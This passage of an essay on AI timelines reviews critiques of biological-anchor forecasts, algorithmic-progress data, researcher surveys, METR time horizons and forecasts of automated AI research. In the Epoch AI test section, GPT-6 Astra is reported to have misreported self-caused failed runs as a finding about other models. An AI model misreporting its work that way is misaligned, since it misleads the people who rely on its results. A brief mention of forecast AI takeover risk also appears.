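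Cotra's colleague Karnofsky (2021), in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defended the model as a way to set limits on when transformative AI will arrive. He argued that if developers can probably afford even some of the more extreme requirements within this century, a forecast that puts transformative AI several centuries away needs a special explanation. Hanson's explanation is that engineers would still have to invent the many tools of intelligence, however much computation they had. Cotra's model avoids this objection only if training finds the tools without anyone designing them. Language models are fairly good evidence that training can do this, at least for mental work.

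*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the averaging. Rough estimates work when each input is off by a modest factor in a random direction. Five inputs that are each off by a factor of two typically give an answer off by less than a factor of five. But the method fails if an input is irrelevant to the question. The post argues that the evolution anchor is irrelevant because over 90% of its computation took place in nematode worms. Alexander's defence is that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so removing them barely changes the date. The post compares this to a government economist whose growth forecast includes a chance of the Second Coming and a chance of aliens arriving with advanced technology. Even if the two cancelled out, the government would doubt the rest of the forecast.

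The comparison is unfair to the horizon anchors, which are at least based on how real networks learn. But it does show that agreement among the anchors is not evidence for any of them, because Cotra chose both the anchors and their weights.

Other critics questioned particular inputs. The blogger Nostalgebraist observed that a long and complicated model could depend on one or two numbers, and that Cotra had admitted to doing "very little research" on algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of the research group Apollo Research thought the model was overconfident because it used single values rather than ranges for the price trend and algorithmic progress. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, Alexander relayed an objection from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, to Cotra's estimate that machine learning was about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain. Cotra had based the estimate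 partly on comparisons between dialysis machines and kidneys, and between solar panels and leaves. Schneider-Joseph argued that these comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they provide almost no evidence about the algorithms of 2020.

### The input that was wrong

In February 2026 Alexander revisited the model in an Astral Codex Ten post, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* The researcher Tom Davidson had made a later version that allowed for AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Alexander relied on John Crox's comparison of that version's inputs with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025.

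Cotra and Davidson forecast the growth in spending and the fall in the price of computation fairly well, which was impressive because it meant foreseeing the boom in data centres. They ignored the trend towards longer training runs. Their one large error was in algorithms, which they expected to improve by about 30% a year but which improved by about 200%. Effective computation therefore grew 10.7-fold a year, combining 3.6-fold growth in computation with a threefold gain from better algorithms.

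Putting the corrected figures into the simplified example shows how much each error mattered. As before, spending slows in 2030.

| Inputs | Growth a year until 2030 | Growth a year after 2030 | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 3.6-fold | 1.8-fold | 2056 |
| Computation corrected | 4.7-fold | 1.8-fold | 2051 |
| Algorithms corrected | 8.3-fold | 4.1-fold | 2035 |
| Both corrected | 10.8-fold | 4.1-fold | 2033 |

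Correcting the algorithms moves the date by 21 years, partly because algorithms can keep improving after spending slows. Crox made the same corrections to Davidson's full model and got 2030.

Cotra had taken her rate mainly from one paper, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the best program of 2019 needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to match its performance. The computation needed had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't directly optimise for a goal that nobody has reached. Later work found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. By 2019, matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, while the most advanced models still had plenty. Cotra's adjustment was not the main problem, because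 even at 68% a year the example gives 2045, ten years later than with the actual rate.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure had more or less settled Cotra's answer in advance, and that if the rate of algorithmic progress had been different, she would have adjusted something else to keep the date respectable. Alexander replied that she had little freedom, since only one suitable study existed and nearly everything else in the model was right. The commenter countered that she did have other ways to reach an earlier date, because in 2022 she had shortened her forecast through about five changes, none of which was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. The exchange didn't settle the matter, but it is a reason to be more suspicious of the weights, which no data constrain, than of the trends.

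Alexander and his critics also disagree about whether Yudkowsky's new method has arrived. Since 2024, developers have improved their models by letting them compute for longer before they answer. Alexander calls this a kink in the trend. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* treats it as the sort of change Yudkowsky had in mind, because it changed the relationship between training computation and ability that Cotra relied on. A commenter on that post replied that the gain is limited because long computation soon costs more than hiring a person.

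Alexander's main evidence for the method is that its corrected date of 2030 matches what well-informed people now expect. Many of them reason from the same trends, so their agreement does not yet show that the method works. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call for independent groups to test influential models of this kind against outcomes, as climate scientists and economists do with theirs.

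### Training computation and algorithms in 2026

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer released data on how the company had trained its models (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that were the most capable of their time, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). That total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). One commenter on that post pointed out that the largest Claude models may have used more.

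From GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP to a model at 10^26, training computation grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly below Epoch AI's average. Each GPT model had used roughly a hundred times as much computation as the one before. At that rate, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 used less computation than its predecessor. Abilities still rose, so algorithms must have contributed more than the 2020 forecasters allowed for.

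Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how much more. They combined 38 benchmarks into one scale of ability and modelled a system's score *C* as

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

where *F* is its training computation, *k* is the gain from using more of it, and *b* is the quality of its algorithms. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same method, and got an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given score therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, every year.

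That figure is very uncertain. The average comes from only three families of models, and the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. The method also assumes that a better algorithm helps small and large models equally, which is often false. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which one technique saves 10% of the cost of a small training run but makes a large run four times as efficient. Some apparent progress in algorithms may therefore depend on developers having more computation. If so, slower growth in computation would also slow progress in algorithms, and the last two dates in the table above would move later.

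The price of computation has fallen by only about a quarter a year, but the amount used in the largest runs has grown at about the same rate as algorithms have improved. This pattern fits Hanson's view that hardware sets the pace for new algorithms, though that view is hard to reconcile with his long forecast.

At three- to sixfold a year, six years of progress make algorithms 700 to 47,000 times as efficient as they were in 2020. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2026 would therefore have needed between 7 × 10^28 and 5 × 10^30 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is above Cotra's lifetime anchor and close to the bottom of her short-horizon range. In the worked example, developers have covered six to eight of the twelve factors of ten.

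However, training computation is becoming a poorer measure of ability. Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities, and it attributes the rise largely to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better in pretraining than the company's reasoning model o3 but scored lower, 137 to 149.

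Forecasters still use Cotra's account of how effective computation grows, but most of them have largely dropped her biological anchors. Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, praised her model but replaced those anchors with his own estimate of the computation required. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) still counts effective computation, but its original model based the requirement on the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete.

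## What do surveys, forecasts and measured abilities say in 2026?

Brain-based estimates infer a date for human-level AI from computing power. Forecasters can also survey AI researchers, or measure what AI systems can do and extend the trend. Researchers in the latest large survey put human-level AI in 2047. Several forecasters who follow the measurements closely think AI could be able to do nearly all mental work by the end of 2027.

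### Four surveys and two definitions

The main surveys are of people who have published at leading AI conferences. For each event, the table gives the year by which respondents, taken together, thought it had a 50% chance of happening.

| Survey | Respondents | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2019 | 296 | 2060 | No figure |
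| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, "high-level machine intelligence" is achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2019 survey used a lower threshold, requiring machines to outperform the typical paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. "Full automation of labour" is achieved when, for every occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than humans.

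Researchers' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence hardly changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys, which probably explains much of the change. The 2023 respondents also gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. It predates the coding agents of the past two years, so researchers might well give an earlier date today.

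The two dates from 2023 are 69 years apart, nearly as far apart as in 2016. Every occupation consists of tasks, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to the time it takes to deploy a working technology across the economy. But respondents to both questions were told to consider only whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

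The order of the questions is a better explanation. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace particular workers, such as surgeons and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. They therefore had a hard case in mind, unlike people who were asked directly about "every task". Most respondents received only one of the two questions, so they could not have noticed the inconsistency.

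Asking respondents for the chance of success within a fixed number of years usually produces later dates than asking for the year by which they see a 50% chance. Sarma and colleagues report that such small changes in wording can move the result by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

Hanson was therefore right that the answers depend heavily on the question. The 2116 date for full automation coincides with the end of the century he allowed for emulation. His objection applies less to the direction of change, because both dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2023. Forecasts on Metaculus have moved much further. Sarma and colleagues say that its forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI, or roughly human-level AI) went from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025, even under definitions that require some robotics.

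### How METR measures the length of a task

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures their ability in units of human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, called the 50% time horizon. It is the time human experts take to do tasks that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the system runs for two hours.

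METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An AI agent then makes six attempts at every task. METR checks the results for cheating and fits a curve that relates the chance of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*. The curve can be written as

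*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half. If *b* were 1, the agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long.

The horizon is an average over very uneven results. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

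Earlier in 2025, OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 210 days over the whole record, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By November 2026, the doubling time being cited was four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate the horizon grows eightfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold if it doubles every 210 days.

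In May 2026, on the day it added an early result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Any longer horizon on the usual chart is therefore partly an extrapolation. The table starts from 16 hours and shows how long it would take to reach longer tasks at two different doubling times, assuming a 40-hour working week.

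| Horizon to reach | Doublings needed | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |

In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, this lowered the top of the error range from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. A 2.3-fold error equals about five months of progress at the current pace, so a mistake about the doubling time would matter more to a long forecast.

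*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that equal multiples of human time represent equal steps in difficulty. Among tasks that take humans about two to thirty minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly in step with the logarithm of human time. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth in horizons less impressive, but not the growth since o3, all of which lies above thirty minutes.

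### What the measure leaves out

METR lists many limitations of its measurements. The tasks come almost entirely from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. The people whose times set the scale have no background knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours, and often less for someone who already knew the code. METR found similar exponential growth in other subjects but very different horizons, which it expects to range over several orders of magnitude across all paid work.

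Even within software, the horizon depends on the type of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the horizon on large programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check is around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, it is a half to a third as long as on METR's. A system with a ten-hour horizon on METR's tasks might therefore manage a five-week programming project with a good automatic test, but fail half the time on ordinary company tasks that take a person four hours.

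AI companies have begun to publish data on their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 23% of research tasks of two to four hours without help in March 2026 and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. These rates are well below what METR's tasks would suggest. Critics such as Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, treat this gap as the central fact about current AI. Still, the rates rose very fast over the seven months.

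METR tried to fill some of the gaps in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's summary, they added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, AI systems designed new AI tests for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful. In another, AI systems graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

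The pattern probably comes from how developers train the systems. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer immediately, as it can in code and mathematics. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures of ability, all weighted towards those two subjects, and cautioned that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up in the same way.

### A model of when AI will automate coding

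The AI Futures Project uses such trends to forecast when AI will reach certain milestones. The first, the Automated Coder, is an AI that a leading developer would choose to keep over its human software engineers. The group's model estimates how much effective computation this requires and accounts for AI speeding up AI research along the way.

The AI Futures Project at first derived its requirement for an Automated Coder from METR's time horizons. It reported that two of its forecasters changed their inputs in April 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also assumed that an Automated Coder would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, he reduced this to one year. Dividing the requirement by three removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate.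 If ten doublings remained, the faster rate would save another 15 months. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

This method has an awkward weakness, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. In August the AI Futures Project therefore added two alternatives. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which the forecasters trust most, uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the simple version of the method assumes that the excess over 1 doubles at a steady rate. If the present uplift is *u*, the uplift of an Automated Coder is *U*, and the excess doubles every *d* months, the wait in months is

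*d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 in August, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of 5 months. The uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings. The table shows the results for other inputs, counting from August 2026.

| Present uplift | Doubling time | Wait | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Kokotajlo's central estimate) | 5 months | 21 months | May 2028 |
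| 4 (Anthropic staff survey, April 2026) | 3.5 months | 9 months | May 2027 |
| 1.04 (Kokotajlo's rough lower bound) | 5 months | 44 months | April 2030 |
| 2 | 10 months | 42 months | February 2030 |

Estimates of the present uplift are uncertain because they rely heavily on programmers' own reports, and Kokotajlo thinks Anthropic's staff probably overestimate it. But using his lower bound delays the forecast date by only two years. A much greater weakness of the method is that the trend could stop, for example because the last coding tasks turn out to be far harder to automate than the first.

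All three methods gave similar dates, which somewhat reassured Kokotajlo. Their agreement is modest evidence, since he chose the inputs for all three and the group admits it may have leaned towards its existing views without noticing. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, thought the model was overconfident. It gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he lowered these to 60% and 80%. All the group's forecasts since August assume that developers go as fast as technology allows, so a deliberate slowdown would make the dates later without showing that the model was wrong.

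### The November revisions

In early November METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz summarizes it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic had been improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. It based this estimate on a combined index of benchmarks, including scores from models that Anthropic had not released. METR reported no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but outsiders cannot check its analysis of bottlenecks because Anthropic redacted it.

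Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, revised the AI Futures Project's forecasts a few days later. METR had guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Since 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7, they took AI to be making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. This is a larger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because research also needs computers, and more productive employees don't increase the supply of those. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect this large by November.

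The update forecasts two later milestones. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" is an AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" is better than the best human experts at almost all mental tasks, and could automate all white-collar work.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
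| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in speed-up per point of measured ability | July or December 2027 |
| Full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The last date moves later if the runs must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May. After weighing these results, all the forecasters expected a Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development substantially. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of one before 2029. An AI that replaces the best researchers could presumably write their code too, so the new forecast implies that coding would also be fully automated by the end of 2027. The forecasters' probabilities for Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. This milestone matters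 most to Hanson's scenario, because such an AI could do the mental work that employers would otherwise want ems for.

The five methods are not fully independent, because most rely on the same few data points from one company, from a year when its models improved unusually fast. METR measured the rise in benchmark scores, but the 80% share is its guess, and the forecast dates depend on the acceleration continuing. The forecasters wrote the update quickly and said that it might contain errors.

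### Alexander, Mowshowitz and Christiano

Scott Alexander, who objected in 2016 that Hanson's date for conventional AI was too late, now gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, according to readers quoting him in a discussion on Astral Codex Ten. Once such an AI exists, he gives a 25% chance that it will be doing half of those jobs within three years, and a 50% chance within ten.

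If the two forecasts are independent, there is a 1 in 16 chance that AI arrives by 2027 and takes over half of knowledge work within the following three years. Several readers offered him bets on white-collar employment at the end of 2027. Those bets would mostly depend on how fast firms adopt AI, so he could lose and still be right about what AI can do. Hanson's scenario also depends on the speed of adoption, since ems could find work during a long delay, but only if they already existed.

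Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, thinks the AI Futures Project has shifted its forecast a little too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Unless there is a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks the METR study should not have surprised anyone, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months.

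According to Forbes Australia, Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the training of AI from human feedback, said in lectures in Toronto in November that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano also told Dwarkesh Patel on a podcast that a takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months. These are forecasts of takeover rather than of human-level AI, but an AI would presumably need to match people at most kinds of mental work to take control from them. The Toronto warning therefore implies a substantial chance of human-level AI by late 2029.

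These forecasters know one another's work and reacted to the same report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent forecasters would be. They also spend their careers on AI and its risks, and people who expected slow progress would be less likely to choose that work. The conference surveys avoid much of this selection bias, but their answers are three years old.

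### What AI systems can do in December 2026

In mathematics, AI systems have settled problems that people had failed to solve for generations. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved it in November. The first version of the proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines.

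AI agents can complete some software projects that would take a programmer weeks, provided a computer can check the result. *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) presented evidence of this in April from a project that METR developed with Epoch AI. Redwood Research had expected time horizons on easily checked tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, not 20 times. Such tasks are common enough to matter commercially, because software developers can often write tests for a program before anyone writes the program.

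Mowshowitz writes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, solved two open problems in theoretical physics, one of them largely without human help. The problems concerned the Hawking–Page transition, in which hot radiation in a certain kind of curved space gives way to a black hole, and the mathematical limits on a class of quantum theories.

Fable 5.2 is also much better than earlier Claude models at controlling robots, even on tasks Anthropic never explicitly trained it for. It has used robots to solve a puzzle cube and unscrew a bottle cap. On RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, it did better than most AI systems built for robotics. Robotic grasping was the subfield that best supported Hanson's slow estimates, so progress there by general models counts against his method. But these results come from a simulation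 and a few demonstrations, and they are still far from the reliable dexterity that a plumber or a surgeon needs.

High-level machine intelligence, as the surveys define it, has not arrived, because no system does every task better and more cheaply than people. The November evaluation found failures in purely mental work as well. Transformative AI has not arrived either, since the economy has not changed as much as it did in the farming or industrial revolution. But the measured abilities show that language models can do more than repeat what people already know.

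### How earlier forecasts turned out

Some forecasts of AI progress were too fast. In early 2025, Greenblatt thought there were reasonable arguments that METR's time horizon might reach eight hours by August, but GPT-5 reached less than two and a half hours. At that year's doubling time, progress was about eight months behind the fast scenario.

*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario from April 2025, has a more mixed record. Even when it was published, its writers expected events to move more slowly than it described. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion as 2028, and those of others on the team as the later 2020s or early 2030s. In August 2026 the group judged that events were moving at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. The scenario had described the coding agents of early 2026 accurately, but China had not merged its AI projects,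 and leading American companies were less secure than it described. Then the November estimate of AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. That is only one measure, so events may still be behind the rest of the scenario.

When recent forecasts have been wrong, they have more often been too slow. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. The AI Futures Project's model also underestimated the speedup. Lifland had moved an earlier model's date for a superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030 to allow for unknown problems. In August he still thought that had been wise, but by November he expected an AI that could replace human researchers to arrive in 2027.

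The longest forecasts were further off. In 2016, researchers expected it to take 80 years for machines to automate the researchers' own profession. Ten years later, OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of its shorter research tasks unaided. Full automation could still take much longer than this progress suggests, but the 2016 forecast would be right only if it took another 70 years.

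## What is the case that transformative AI is still decades or more away?

People who expect a long wait for transformative AI make three claims. Some think AI's abilities will stall before it can do most jobs. Some think the abilities will keep growing but firms and governments will take decades to reorganise around them. Others expect society to slow development on purpose. Evidence for one claim often doesn't support the others. Weak productivity figures, for example, could mean either that AI can't do the work or that it can but most firms haven't tried it yet. Slow adoption gives little support to Hanson's forecast, because firms that took decades to adopt AI would presumably be slow to hire ems as well.

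### Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work

Some of the best evidence that AI still lacks important abilities comes from Epoch AI, which tested models on work its own staff do. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It scored each task against a list of what it would require from an employee, so a score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could safely hand the task to the model. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

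A second round in November again tested six models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index.

The models did worst where the work needed judgement. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about those models. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too cluttered to read easily, despite having many examples of Epoch AI's house style. In November, the models reused existing ideas in research tasks, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred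 their own output to better human work, which makes it harder for them to correct themselves.

A score of 65% can overstate how close AI is to doing the job. Hong and colleagues point out that the models may be meeting the easier requirements, and that staff would have rejected or revised every one of these results if a person had submitted it. But requiring work that staff would accept unrevised can also make progress look slower than it is. Suppose a task has 20 independent requirements. A model that meets each one 82% of the time will meet all 20 in only 2% of attempts. At 95% it succeeds in 36% of attempts, and at 99% in 82%. Real requirements are not independent, but a model could still be nearly useless for a job until shortly before it can take the job over. This has already happened with one task, a simple chart-making exercise. Epoch AI removed it from the test because Fable 5.1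 usually gets it right first time, and now partly automates that step in its daily work.

An earlier test of office work shows the same gap between partial and complete success. In June, The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* described a benchmark of 91 tasks from projects that would take people several weeks, with the information scattered across thousands of messages and files. Claude Fable 5 had the best average score but met every requirement on 3% of the tasks.

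AI is further behind at physical work. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a November test in which nine language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot. All nine could steer it through a warehouse, but none got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes in the rack. Ordinary engineering may fix part of the problem. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, better control software raised GPT-6.2 Astra's success at standing three bottles upright from five of ten attempts to all ten, without any change to the model.

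These tests show that the abilities are missing now, but they are weak evidence of how long they will stay missing. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* gives the cautionary example of the economists Frey and Osborne, who assumed in 2013 that computers could take over a task only if programmers could plan for every contingency. Networks that learn from unlabelled data soon made that assumption obsolete. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than its predecessor had a month earlier, if the two rounds are comparable, while OpenAI's newer model did no better than its older one.

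### Erdil's case for a wait of decades

In April 2025, Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, gave a median of about 20 years for AI to automate all remote work, with a 30% chance of it happening within ten years (*The case for multi-decade AI timelines*). His forecast had been longer in *AI Timelines*, a 2023 debate, where his median for AI being able to do 99% of fully remote jobs was 40 years, compared with 13 for Cotra and 4 for Kokotajlo.

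Erdil's main argument uses revenue, because he knows of no benchmark that measures how much remote work AI can do. People in the United States earn about $7.4 trillion a year in jobs they could do from home. He estimated the worldwide figure at about $20 trillion, allowing for poorer countries having fewer such jobs. He then calculated that the revenue of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing at its recent rate.

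He expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies. Their combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. A simplified version of his calculation shows how much the result depends on this slowdown. It assumes that revenue has to double seven times and that the first doubling takes a year.

| Change in the growth rate after each doubling | Years for seven doublings |
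|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| Falls by 10% | 10 |
| Falls by 30% (close to Erdil's forecast) | 26 |
| Falls by half (revenue grows in a straight line) | 127 |

The slowdown has not come yet. Erdil put the AI industry's annual revenue in early 2025 in the low tens of billions of dollars. In November 2026 the economist Jared Bernstein put it at just under $300 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*. The two figures may not count the same companies, but they suggest that revenue has been doubling about every six months. Six more doublings would take it to about $20 trillion. If the growth rate falls by 30% after each doubling, revenue would reach that level around 2035 if the first doubling takes six months, or around 2044 if it takes a year. Revenue may also be the wrong measure. If competition made AI much cheaper than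 people, AI could do all remote work while bringing in far less than $20 trillion.

Erdil doubts that AI will be so cheap at first, because of Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers are best at things people find hard and worst at things people find easy. He estimates that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about a thousand times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at online research. He expects that AI will need about as much computation as the brains it replaces to do the tasks that are automated last. If each brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, the world's brains together perform nearly 10^25 FLOP/s. All of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 could perform about 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s, roughly two thousand times less.

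That comparison overstates the shortfall, because AI would not have to replace everybody's brain. If 500 million people do remote work for 40 hours a week, about 120 million are working at any moment. Matching them would take 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP/s, thirty times the capacity at the end of 2024. If capacity doubles every year, it will reach that level in five years, compared with eleven years to match the whole of humanity.

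Erdil also thought AI was unlikely to speed up its own development much until it had automated a good part of the economy. AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. He gave about a 10% chance that, at some point in the following decade, algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months without much growth in the supply of chips. METR's finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace of improvement counts somewhat against him, but a doubling is well short of tenfold, and Anthropic was also using more computation. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small trial in which people using Claude Fable 5 to speed up a training script needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Opus 4.6. That task had an easily measured goal, which research often lacks. Early results in Owen's *Can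 AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) indicate that AI cannot yet do the whole job of AI research and development.

His critics reply that he treats AI workers as roughly equivalent to people. An AI research team that thought fifty times faster and more cleverly than any human team, they say, would choose better experiments and waste fewer chips. Nobody has measured how many experiments better thinking can replace, so the size of this effect is still a guess.

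Automating remote work would not by itself transform the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. By Erdil's figures, remote jobs account for 46% of US wages. Suppose AI did all that work for free, the displaced workers moved into the remaining jobs, and the economy still needed both kinds of work in the same proportions. Output would rise by a factor of 1/0.54, a one-time gain of 85%. Faster growth would have to come from machines that do physical work, or from new technology that AI researchers invent. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil's median date for US growth above 5% a year was 2055 to 2060, at least ten years later than his date for automating remote work.

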